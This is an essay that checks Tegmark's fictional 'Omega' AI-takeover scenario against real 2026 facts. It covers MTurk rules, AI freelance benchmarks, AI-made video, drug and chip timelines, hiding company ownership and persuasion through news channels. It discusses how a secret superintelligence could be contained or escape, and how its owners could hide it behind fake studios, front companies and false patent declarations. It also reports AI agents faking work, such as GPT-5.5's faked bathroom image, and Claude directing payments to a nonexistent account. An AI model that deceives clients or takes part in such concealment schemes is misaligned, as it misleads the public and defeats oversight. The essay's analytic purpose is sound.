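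- Applicants had to complete a tax interview, giving a name and a permanent address, before they could work. Workers in the United States also needed a valid taxpayer number.
- Amazon checked each worker's identity automatically, usually within minutes, and a failed check was final.
- Amazon limited how many tasks a worker could do in a day, partly to stop people from using robots or scripts.
- Requesters had up to 30 days to approve and pay for a task.
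- Amazon held a new worker's earnings until at least ten days after the first task. After that, workers could transfer money once a day at most.

Invented people would fail a working identity check, so the Omegas would need thousands of stolen or borrowed identities and somewhere to send the money. They could get around the ten-day wait by doing a few tasks by hand on each account beforehand. But with one transfer a day, their money could double at most once a day. The six doublings that take two days in the story would take six days, or the team would need to start with more money.

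Amazon also suspended accounts in large numbers. Computer Weekly reports that the workers' group Turkopticon received about 150 reports of lost access within days of posting an online form, and 305 within about two weeks. The suspensions concerned the status of workers' accounts with Amazon's payment service. Similar suspensions could have shut down part of the Omegas' workforce even if nobody suspected an AI.

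Tegmark was more accurate when he wrote that nobody would notice an AI that did the tasks well. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, who found that up to 46% of MTurk workers used AI models to complete tasks. That estimate came from one small experiment in which workers summarised research abstracts, so it does not describe the whole site. But these workers were real people with genuine accounts, who had already passed whatever checks Amazon made.

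Nobody can now repeat the scheme on MTurk. Amazon stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), closed the site permanently on 30 September. The company gave no reason beyond an "assessment" of its services. Krista Pawloski of Turkopticon told reporters that the site had been declining for years as workers moved to rival platforms.

### How much paid remote work AI can do

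An Omega team starting in late 2026 would have to look elsewhere, perhaps to platforms where freelancers sell larger pieces of work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of how much of this work AI can do alone. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. Together the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with that of a paid professional. The agent's score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good.

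The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in the 10 November ranking, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Some of the rise up to July may have come from better test conditions, because for that round the testers gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its work.

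The Omegas would also need this work to pay for its computing. In July the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and the average project was worth about $580. An agent that attempted every project and succeeded in 15.8% of them would earn about $92 per attempt, less than it was allowed to spend. At 41.3% it would earn about $240. If the limit was still $150, it would earn at least $1.60 for each dollar spent, not far below the Omegas' two dollars. This rough calculation assumes that expensive projects are no harder for AI than cheap ones and that clients pay nothing for work they reject. A seller could do better by taking only the kinds of work AI does best, such as sound effects, logos and written reports.

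To sell only good work, though, the team has to know which work is good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as successes, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and its 3D model was crude. A freelancer who delivers work like this soon loses clients, but the automated judge is poor at catching such fakes because it would have to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it.

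Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, caution that the projects in such tests are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession. The index also leaves out conversations with clients and jobs that run for months. These limits matter less for the Omegas than for employment forecasts, because the Omegas want self-contained jobs that need little conversation. However, their clients would know about AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork published in November 2026, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work. Some of them could run an AI system themselves instead of paying someone else to do it.

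Running a business takes more than completing commissions. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the AI-testing company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and for a time told them to pay into an account that did not exist. Newer models with better tools did much better in a second phase later that year, though staff could still persuade them to make bad deals.

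These trials are about a year older than the leading models of November 2026, so they are a poor guide to what AI can now do. They also test an ability that the Omegas do not yet need from Prometheus. Five-cent transcriptions involve no haggling, and when the team moves on to larger businesses, people buy the advertisements and recruit the staff because the team does not trust Prometheus to do either.

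### Why the Omegas reject shares and games

Once the Omegas can put no more money into MTurk, they look for the business with the highest rate of return. They first consider the stock market, but new rules limit what they can do with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The rules follow a crash the year before, which Tegmark invents for the story. The team also expects to earn far more by selling its own products.

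That reasoning depends on how well the products sell. A trader who made 1% every working day would multiply the original sum about twelvefold in a year. That is an exceptional return by normal standards, but the gain would be tiny compared with the income of a business that takes in $100 million a day after three months. If the products sold less well, trading would look better. Trading also needs no audience and leaves no product for journalists to ask about.

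The Omegas next turn to computer games, believing that Prometheus could make a hit in 24 hours with $1 million of computing. If the game brought in $250 million in a week, their money would have doubled about eight times in eight days, a return of 3% an hour. To earn that much at $60 a copy, the game would have to sell more than four million copies in its first week, without a known studio or series behind it. They would promote it by having Prometheus pose as enthusiastic players online. The team plans to release more games every day and doesn't expect to saturate the market, although players' time is limited.

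A security specialist on the team raises a different objection, that a game could let Prometheus escape. The Omegas can't fully understand the programs it writes, so they run the MTurk programs inside a "virtual machine", software that imitates a very simple computer with no internet connection. For a transcription, one audio file goes in and one text file comes out, then the system erases everything and reinstalls the program. A game with elaborate graphics needs full access to the player's computer, so the team can't confine it this way. A curious player might also take the code apart and find out what was inside. The same objection rules out most other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and leaves the Omegas with things that people can just read or watch.

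## A film and television company with no visible artists

The Omegas want a product that sells for a lot of money, needs no factory and is simple enough for people to check before release. Films meet these conditions, and the team believes that Prometheus can't use them to escape, as it might with games. By the end of the first month, though, the site offers dozens of series. If 30 of them gained one 45-minute episode a day, the team would have to check 22.5 hours of new video daily, not counting versions in other languages.

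The Omegas begin with animation because live-action films would make people ask who the actors are. Prometheus soon learns to simulate actors that viewers could not tell from real people. The Omegas hold this ability back and use semi-realistic animated characters, in genres that compete with ordinary television drama.

### The cover story

The Omegas invent human artists to hide the fact that their AI makes the company's animated films. Officially, the company buys most of its programmes from independent producers, typically high-tech startups in poor regions. In the Nautilus version, these suppliers are in places such as Tiruchirappalli in southern India and Yakutsk in Siberia, where the team expects few journalists to go. The company hires people there only for marketing and administration. These employees tell anyone who asks that the production team works somewhere else and is not giving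 interviews. The company promotes its invented artists with the slogan "Channeling the world's creative talent".

As the company succeeds, some people speculate that it has strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's. The Omegas spend a small part of their revenue on disinformation. Spokespeople in a new Manhattan office repeat the cover story, and screenwriters around the world develop new series without knowing that Prometheus exists. The network of subcontractors is so confusing that most employees assume others are doing the bulk of the work.

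The towns are poorly chosen. Tiruchirappalli has about a million people and an international airport. Yakutsk has a real film industry, nicknamed Sakhawood, which foreign reporters have written about, and its film-makers would soon ask one another who was working for the famous new studio. The volume of work is also hard to explain. Netflix planned just over 30 international original series for all of 2018, while the Omegas release dozens of series in a month. That output implies thousands of animators, who would normally appear in credits, show their work to other employers and change jobs.

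A team starting in 2026 could admit to using AI and hide only how good its AI was, so it would not need imaginary studios. But it might lose its copyrights, leaving anyone free to copy its films and sell toys of its characters. Creative Bloq's *Will OpenAI's Critterz make or break AI filmmaking?* notes that courts have so far ruled that AI art cannot be copyrighted. The makers of *Critterz*, an animated feature planned in 2025 with OpenAI's support, hoped that using human voice actors and sketch artists would give them some protection.

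### A hundred million dollars a day

The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents. On opening day there are three series of three episodes, so a viewer who buys everything spends $2.94. Three months later the site takes in more than $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year. At full price, $100 million buys 204 million episodes, and discounts for buying a whole series would raise that number. At 45 minutes per episode, customers are watching 153 million hours of paid video a day.

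The table compares the Omegas' company with Netflix, using Netflix's letters to shareholders (Netflix, 2018; Netflix, 2026) and the viewing figure from its annual report for 2017.

| | Omegas after three months | Netflix in 2017 | Netflix in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $36.5 billion | $11.7 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Revenue per day | $100 million | $32 million | $124 million |
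| Hours watched per day | 153 million, paid episodes only | Over 140 million | About 520 million (second half) |
| Revenue per hour watched | 65 cents | About 23 cents | About 25 cents (second half) |
| Paid memberships at year end | Not given | 110.6 million | Over 325 million |
| Marketing | Not given | $1.3 billion | $3.3 billion |

Tegmark's figures are consistent with one another. Revenue grows from $10 million a day after one month to $100 million after three, or about 3.2-fold a month. At that rate, it would be about $32 million a day after two months, when the Omegas overtake Netflix in the story. They would need longer today. RTTNews' *Netflix Q3 Profit Jumps 44% As Revenues Rise* (2026) gives the company's revenue forecast for 2026 as $51.1 billion, or $140 million a day.

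The viewing time is large but not absurd. It is less than a third of what Netflix's members now watch, and Netflix has under 10% of television time in its major markets. The price is harder to believe, because the Omegas earn nearly three times as much per hour of viewing as Netflix does. Tegmark calls their site cheaper than the competition, but that is true only for occasional viewers. Netflix collected about $9.40 a month from each paying member in 2017, which would buy only 19 episodes from the Omegas. The average membership was used for about 36 hours of viewing a month, or 48 episodes, which would cost more than $23 on the Omegas' site.

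The Omegas also have to find 102 million customers, if each watches two paid episodes a day. In 2017 Netflix spent $1.3 billion on marketing and gained 24 million memberships, about $54 for each. This measure is crude because some of the money went to keeping existing members or replacing those who left. At that rate, 102 million customers would cost $5.5 billion, while steady growth would bring the Omegas only about $2.5 billion in their first three months. Even if they spent all of it on advertising, more than half the audience would have to come by word of mouth. At launch they have perhaps $5 million from Mechanical Turk, enough to win fewer than 100,000 customers at Netflix's rate.

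Card fees are also a problem for 49-cent payments. A common fee for online sellers in the United States is 2.9% plus 30 cents, which comes to 31 cents on each payment. Selling credit in blocks of $10 solves this by cutting the fee to about 6%. Payment firms may still hold back part of a new seller's income when its sales jump, and the Omegas need that money for advertisements.

### What AI video can do

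Prometheus makes films much as an animation studio does. It writes a screenplay, builds simulated characters and renders the images with ray tracing, which calculates how light would travel through a three-dimensional scene. Each character is a stored model, so it looks the same in every shot.

Most video generators of 2025 and 2026 instead produce video directly from a written description or a reference image, a few seconds at a time. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, made eight-second clips, so a 45-minute episode would need almost 340 of them. A face, a coat or a room can change from one clip to the next, and someone has to notice the change and generate the clip again.

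Short episodes hide this weakness, which helps explain why AI video took over Chinese micro-dramas first. PetaPixel's *AI is Killing Off Chinese Microdramas* (2026) describes these as phone series of 20 to 100 episodes, each at most two minutes long and ending on a cliffhanger. Producers turned to AI after ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. By April, people in the industry told reporters they could use over 90% of the footage they generated, according to Xinhua's *China's micro-drama boom meets AI as industry shifts toward quality* (2026).

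Costs vary enormously with the quality of the work. The table's entry for Prometheus's first film, which used up most of a day's $1 million profit, is based on an assumed length of 100 minutes.

| Production | Approximate cost per minute |
|---|---|
| Prometheus's first film (computing) | $10,000 |
| An ordinary AI micro-drama, 120 minutes, made by five people in a week | $18 |
| *Guixu*, a science-fiction series of twelve eight-minute episodes (computing) | $300 |
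| *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a 100-minute cinema film | $15,000 |

The second row comes from Il Giornale's *Popolari e sempre più visti* (2026). The third comes from *L'IA génère 9 miniséries chinoises sur 10* by Lautier, who says that filming a series like *Guixu* would cost roughly ten times as much. So Tegmark was right that computing would make films cheap, and real costs have already fallen below those of the first weekend in his story. At $300 a minute, a 45-minute episode costs $13,500, which the Omegas would recover from about 28,000 sales.

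He was also right about dubbing. In the story, commentators admire characters whose mouths and even hand gestures match each language. In May 2025 the Swedish film *Watch the Skies* opened in American cinemas after the company Flawless used AI to fit the actors' mouths to English dialogue. Ordinary AI translation and dubbing have cut the cost of preparing a micro-drama for foreign viewers by more than 90%, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in Global Times' *Romance and suspense are carrying Chinese AI micro-dramas abroad. What comes next?* (2026).

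### Making a hit

The same article reports the closest real match to the Omegas' sales. *The Persian Revenge*, an AI micro-drama, reportedly cost $443 to make and brought in over $500,000 from paying viewers within 72 hours of its release on an international platform. If the claim is true, a tiny team can earn a thousand times its costs in three days. The Omegas would still need about 600 series selling at that pace at once to take in $100 million a day.

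Few series do nearly as well. Chinese producers released about 490,000 micro-dramas in the first nine months of 2026, more than 90% of them made with AI, according to Global Times' *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026). An executive at the technology company Kunlun Tech counted about 2,450 hits, or 0.5%. At that rate, the Omegas would have about a one-in-six chance of at least one hit if they released 36 series. Prometheus is supposed to do far better because it can predict what audiences will like. Nobody has shown that an AI system can do this reliably, and the Chinese producers mostly make a great many series and hope that one succeeds.

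Cheap production has also driven down what each series earns. Lautier reports that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, cut its payments by 90% in a year, to 5 to 10 yuan per 10,000 views. *Guixu* cost nearly 200,000 yuan in computing, so it would need at least 200 million views to pay for itself at those rates. The Omegas avoid this drop in earnings only because nobody else has a Prometheus. Even the whole Chinese micro-drama industry, including series with real actors, expects to take in about $18 billion in 2026, half of what the Omegas would make in a year at their three-month pace.

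Longer films have done worse. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, about a world ruined by its reliance on algorithms, opened across China on 23 October 2026 and was the first fully AI-made feature to get a wide release there. It had more than 10,000 screenings on its first day, and City News Service's *China's First Fully AI-Made Cinema Feature Draws Sparse Audiences* reports roughly one viewer per screening. The film cost over 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, and Realtid's *AI-film släpptes på bio* (2026) reports first-month takings of 1.9 million yuan. Some reviewers liked the pictures and music, but others complained of faces that changed, lips that did not match the words and a disjointed story.

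The film is a poor test of the best tools available in late 2026, because its makers began more than two years earlier and, according to Realtid, started over five times as the technology changed. It is also a poor test of AI working alone. Volný's *Čína natočila první celovečerní film pomocí AI* (2026) says that nearly 100 people worked on the film and that people wrote the script, designed the shots and directed. Enikos' *Κίνα*, which draws on a Guardian report, says instead that the makers used an AI tool called Bowen for the script, but that people did the editing.

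The Omegas' process involves no human direction. An executive at Kunlun said that even with the best video models, his company's success rate in turning 100 generated clips into one good drama had never exceeded 20%, and he blamed how people organised the work. *The Persian Revenge* and *Guixu* also had human creators. Nobody has yet demonstrated a system that conceives, makes and selects its own series and keeps producing hits month after month.

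### How viewers respond to AI-made work

Experiments suggest that the Omegas are wise to hide that an AI made their films. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, randomly labelled AI-made pictures as the work of a human or an AI. People rated the pictures labelled as human work higher for beauty, depth and worth. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, found that ordinary readers did slightly worse than chance at telling AI poems from famous poets' work. Readers tended to prefer the AI poems, but rated poems lower when told that an AI had written them.

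These were still pictures and short poems, and a label may matter less to someone who wants to know how an episode ends. Qingge Gao, a Chinese director quoted by PetaPixel, said that most people who watch micro-dramas don't care whether AI made them. The format has grown in China, which has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. But most of these viewers pay little or nothing, while the Omegas charge for every episode after the first. According to City News Service, a cinema publicist told the Chinese outlet Shangyou News that people used to watching AI animation for free might hesitate to buy a ticket.

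Viewers may also care about the artists. In the same year as *Sanxingdui*, the crude handmade animation *Niu Lai* earned more than 64 million yuan in Chinese cinemas on a budget of less than 100,000. Many people went to see it because of the mother and son who had spent five years making it. The Omegas could invent a similar story about how a film was made, but they would have no real artists to give interviews.

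### Watermarks and records of origin

Since 2017, companies have developed two main ways to identify AI-made video. One is a watermark, an invisible pattern that software can detect. Google adds one called SynthID to video from its own generators. The other is a signed record attached to the file, which lists the camera or software that produced it and any later edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google, publishes the leading standard for these records.

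A watermark would not expose the Omegas, because they control Prometheus and can leave it out. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic video in a machine-readable form, but a team already hiding its AI would ignore the rule. Software that looks for the typical flaws of known generators would probably fail too. Prometheus ray-traces its films from three-dimensional models, so they would resemble ordinary computer animation.

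A missing record would look suspicious only if all honest studios supplied one and streaming sites required it. In that case, the Omegas could pass their films through standard animation software and attach a valid record naming that software. The signature shows who vouched for the file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether a person or Prometheus designed the characters. A journalist would learn more from the payroll, because a studio with thousands of animators has to pay thousands of salaries.

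## Inventions sold through front companies

Within months, the Omegas start spending their film money on physical products such as batteries, chips and drugs. Unlike films, these require factories, so the team now depends on large numbers of scientists and engineers who know nothing about Prometheus. It also needs front companies, which look independent but which the Omegas secretly own and direct.

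The Omegas don't let Prometheus run robotic factories, because they fear it would use them to escape. Instead, they hire leading scientists and engineers at several sites and give them research reports that Prometheus has written. The engineers at each site believe the reports come from colleagues at the others. The reports describe new physical effects and manufacturing methods, which the engineers test and learn to use. In the Nautilus version, Prometheus predicts how long people will take to understand and build each thing, and starts with tools that they can master quickly and then use to make better tools. Within two years, the teams build much better computers, which all go to Prometheus.

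Other inventions go on sale, each from a different start-up. A South Korean firm launches a battery, a Finnish firm a cheap solar panel, and a German firm a wire that superconducts (carries current without loss) at room temperature. Companies in Boston and California test a weight-loss drug and a cancer drug, and robot makers appear all over the world. Lawyers use chains of intermediaries to hide the Omegas' control of all these firms.

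Tegmark says ordinary research takes years largely because people work by trial and error. Prometheus already knows the next steps, so the only limit is how quickly it can guide people to understand and build the right things, though how far this is true depends on the field.

### Mathematics

Mathematics comes closest to Tegmark's description. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by a model it had not released. It claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

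None of this needed a laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Among the others, a sign error invalidated one argument and a construction that two more papers relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also repaired 14 manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research at this level.

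The model made progress on roughly 9% of the about 4,000 problems it had tried. A low success rate does limited harm in mathematics, because checking a proof takes less work than building something. If Prometheus had ten designs for a battery and only one worked, engineers might have to build all ten to find it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model.

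People are now the slow part of this process, as Tegmark predicted. The same model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI released the solution on 8 September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians were still trying to follow it almost two months later. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, though Hansen thought the Lean version probably did solve the problem. OpenAI also had a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. It was 1,147 pages long, so one careful reading at ten pages a day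 would take 115 days. OpenAI was holding it back while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

Prometheus is supposed to avoid this delay by teaching well, but a machine can be better at discovery than at explanation. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The Omegas' engineers have more reason to read Prometheus's reports because they think colleagues wrote them, but they would also want to ask those colleagues questions. Prometheus could write the answers, but the Omegas would have to pass on every message.

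### Biology and materials

Searching existing data can be just as fast in biology, but the work that follows is slower. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside one of these genes. This arrangement is similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

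Human scientists did all the laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, and the enzyme system's function remained unknown. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. After one day, an Omega start-up in the same position would have a promising lead but no product to sell.

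Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same system for four years without publishing. The team had shared key findings with Claude while using it for code and manuscripts, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. The Omegas would face many disputes like this one, because other people are usually working on the same problem as an inventor and would want to know how an unknown start-up had overtaken them.

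Machines can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, often saves biologists from having to measure them. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over decades, and no such collection exists for materials that nobody has made. In 2023 the team behind a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and others re-examined the data and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials.

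### From a drug candidate to a pharmacy

Drugs are the clearest exception to Tegmark's claim. Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, reports that drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, and that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time for clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Ten weeks is only about 2% of a ten-year development time.

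Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, shows how far AI has shortened the early stages of drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule, and had a candidate after about 18 months, in February 2021. The first patients in a phase II trial, which tests whether a drug seems to work, received it in June 2023. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, more than four years after Insilico chose the candidate. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so a larger one still had to confirm the benefit.

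Prometheus might do much better. The table shows a very fast lawful route to sale in the United States for the Boston company's weight-loss drug, assuming nothing goes wrong. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the review times and the 30-day wait before human trials. Its draft guidance from 2007 calls for about 4,500 people in the main trials and a year of treatment at the full dose. The other durations are optimistic assumptions.

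| Step | Months | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Making test batches and running the first animal safety studies | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting period before the first human dose | 1 | 7 |
| Phase I (safety in a small group) | 4 | 11 |
| Phase II (effect and dose) | 6 | 17 |
| Phase III, recruiting patients and raising them to the full dose | 5 | 22 |
| Phase III, one year at the full dose | 12 | 34 |
| Analysis and application | 2 | 36 |
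| FDA review | 2 to 8 | 38 to 44 |

The two-month review is possible only under a scheme that the FDA began in 2025 for drugs it considers national priorities. Even with that review, the drug goes on sale more than three years after Prometheus designs it. The drug is still in phase III trials two years after the launch, when the Omegas begin using their news channels for persuasion.

Some real drugs have been developed faster in special circumstances. Pfizer first made nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of its Covid pill Paxlovid, in July 2020 and received emergency authorisation for the pill 17 months later. That was during a pandemic, and the trial had to follow patients for only about a month to see whether the pill kept them out of hospital. Regulators approved the lung-cancer drug osimertinib 32 months after the first human dose, based on phase II trials alone.

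Both drugs are in phase II trials, which the table reaches after 11 months. Tegmark does not say that either goes on lawful sale, only that a rumoured Indian firm sells something similar on the black market. His timing is therefore possible, but the drugs would earn nothing lawfully for years. The Boston company also says its drug has no side effects, which no phase II trial could prove. If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

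Better predictions would help most by preventing failures. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a company that always picked the right molecule would save a great deal of money. But it would still need a year-long trial to learn the effects of taking a drug for a year.

### Chips, batteries and robots

Two years is a tight schedule for new computer hardware if the Omegas build their own chip factory. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, John VerWey (2021) found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of about 680 days from the start of construction to production. If the Omegas started building on launch day, they would have about 50 days left, and a batch of advanced chips can take three months to make. They would also need machines to print the circuits. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines, and its customers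 order well ahead. Even building around the clock, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took from April 2022 to December 2024 to construct its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, and start production.

The schedule is easier to meet if the Omegas design chips and pay an existing factory to make them. Google took 15 months to design its first specialised AI chip, have it made and install it in its data centres. The chip ran trained AI models 15 to 30 times as fast as the ordinary processors of the time. Prometheus could plausibly do the same within two years, although an outside manufacturer would see the designs. Developing entirely new manufacturing methods would probably take longer.

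The consumer products face physical limits as well. The Korean battery stores twice as much energy as a laptop battery at half the weight and charges in under a minute. A laptop battery holds about 60 watt-hours, so the new one holds about 120. Charging it in a minute takes about 7,200 watts, roughly four times what an ordinary American wall socket can supply. The Finnish solar panel is twice as efficient as its best competitors, or about 45% efficient by 2017 standards. A cell made from one light-absorbing material cannot exceed about 33% in ordinary sunlight, so the panel would need several layers of different materials, and such panels have so far been expensive to make.

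Nobody has confirmed a material that superconducts at room temperature and normal pressure. A South Korean team claimed to have one, called LK-99, in July 2023, but laboratories around the world tried to copy it and within about a month had traced its strange behaviour to impurities. The German wire in the story does work, but any rival could buy some and analyse its composition, so the Omegas would have trouble keeping the discovery to themselves.

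Tegmark allows years for the robots to replace most workers in farming, manufacturing, construction and several other industries, and building enough robots would take years. Replacing a billion people would take about 333 million robots if each one, by working day and night, did the work of three people. Factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If makers started at that rate and doubled output every year, they would need a little over nine years to build 333 million.

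### Hiding the owner

Most of the new firms do not sell shares to the public, so they avoid the detailed reports that listed companies publish for investors. They still have to deal with rules meant to identify their owners.

In the European Union, companies must tell a national register who ultimately owns or controls them (their "beneficial owners"), even if they are held through intermediaries. The usual threshold is a stake of about 25%, so five Omegas with 20% each would fall below it, but the rules also cover people who control a firm by other means. The Finnish and German firms would therefore have to lie, perhaps by naming someone who owned them only on paper. The registers rely heavily on what companies declare. The EU's highest court ended general public access to the registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, but a 2024 directive gives journalists a right to search them.

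Company owners can hide more easily in the United States. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, about 32 million companies were due to report their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there. The Boston and California firms would therefore not have to report. The original rules also exempted most companies with more than 20 full-time employees and $5 million in sales, so successful Omega firms would soon have been exempt anyway. Banks would still ask who owned the firms when they opened accounts.

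In 2025, an American buyer had to notify the authorities of most deals above $126.4 million and identify its ultimate parent. Such merger controls would rarely affect the start-ups, because the Omegas could found new firms instead of buying existing ones. But if those firms came to dominate their markets, competition authorities could open monopoly investigations and demand internal documents.

Patents are a greater risk. Courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that only a human can be an inventor, in cases brought by Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as the inventor on patent applications. Under the American patent office's guidance of November 2025, AI is a tool, and the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. No person conceived Prometheus's inventions, so the Omegas would need people to sign false declarations. Patent examiners seldom investigate such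 claims, but a rival sued for copying the battery could question the supposed inventors under oath. If they could not explain how they had the idea, the firm could lose the patent.

The number of patent applications would attract less attention. Inventors worldwide filed about 3.55 million in 2023, so 10,000 from the Omegas would add less than 0.3%. But patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, and each application must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. Competitors could therefore study Prometheus's early ideas before the end of the second year.

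Lawyers can hide a company's owners for decades, as they did for Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The American and West German intelligence services secretly bought it in 1970, and a law firm in Liechtenstein concealed the purchase behind shell companies. The Germans left in the early 1990s and the Americans sold the business in 2018. Some employees and customers became suspicious, and newspapers reported possible links to intelligence agencies, but the full story of the ownership came out only in 2020. However, Crypto AG was a single small firm, and two governments protected it. Its sales in 1975 were about $19 million, and the Omegas' film company brings in that much in less than five hours.

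Research spending too low to explain a start-up's inventions would be more likely to expose the Omegas than large profits, which a firm with a far better battery ought to make. CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries, spent about $2.6 billion on research and development in 2024. People would expect an unknown start-up that easily beat it to have laboratories, failed prototypes and years of bills. The start-ups would also need money before they had any sales. If much of it came from one film company, tax inspectors and banks could trace the payments through the intermediaries, even if each firm's own accounts looked normal.

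They might still fail to act. Starting in 2000, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned American regulators that Bernard Madoff's steady investment returns looked fraudulent. The fraud continued until 2008, when clients asked for more money than Madoff had.

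## News channels, persuasion and elections

The Omegas' news channels are free and carry no advertisements. Unlike the team's other businesses, they lose money on purpose, and the film company covers their costs. The team presents them as a public service. Tegmark divides the strategy into two phases. The Omegas build trust for about a year, and from about year two they use it to change what people believe and how they vote.

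### Earning trust

In the first phase, the Omegas hire talented journalists at high salaries and let them expose real scandals. They also pay anyone who sends in something newsworthy, which seems to explain why their channels are usually first with a story. In the Nautilus version, Prometheus finds many of these stories by monitoring the internet, and the team falsely credits them to citizen journalists. Because the Omegas keep Prometheus offline, they must constantly supply it with fresh data, perhaps through a link that carries data only inwards.

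In a politically divided country, the Omegas run one channel for each side under apparently separate owners. When possible, they use proxies to buy the channels each side already watches, then remove the advertisements and add their own content. Where a government censors the news, they comply at first, under the internal slogan "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth". Prometheus advises them on which politicians to flatter, which to expose and which to bribe. Rival networks cannot make a profit against a better, free product, and many sell to groups the Omegas secretly control.

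The Omegas can easily afford this. The BBC World Service reaches more than 300 million people a week on a budget of about £370 million a year, and the Omegas' film company takes in that much about every five days. But a large budget does not guarantee an audience. In 2013 the Qatari-funded network Al Jazeera bought an American cable channel for about $500 million, hired hundreds of journalists and launched Al Jazeera America, a serious news channel with fewer advertisements than its competitors. It often drew fewer than 40,000 viewers in the evening, and Al Jazeera closed it in 2016.

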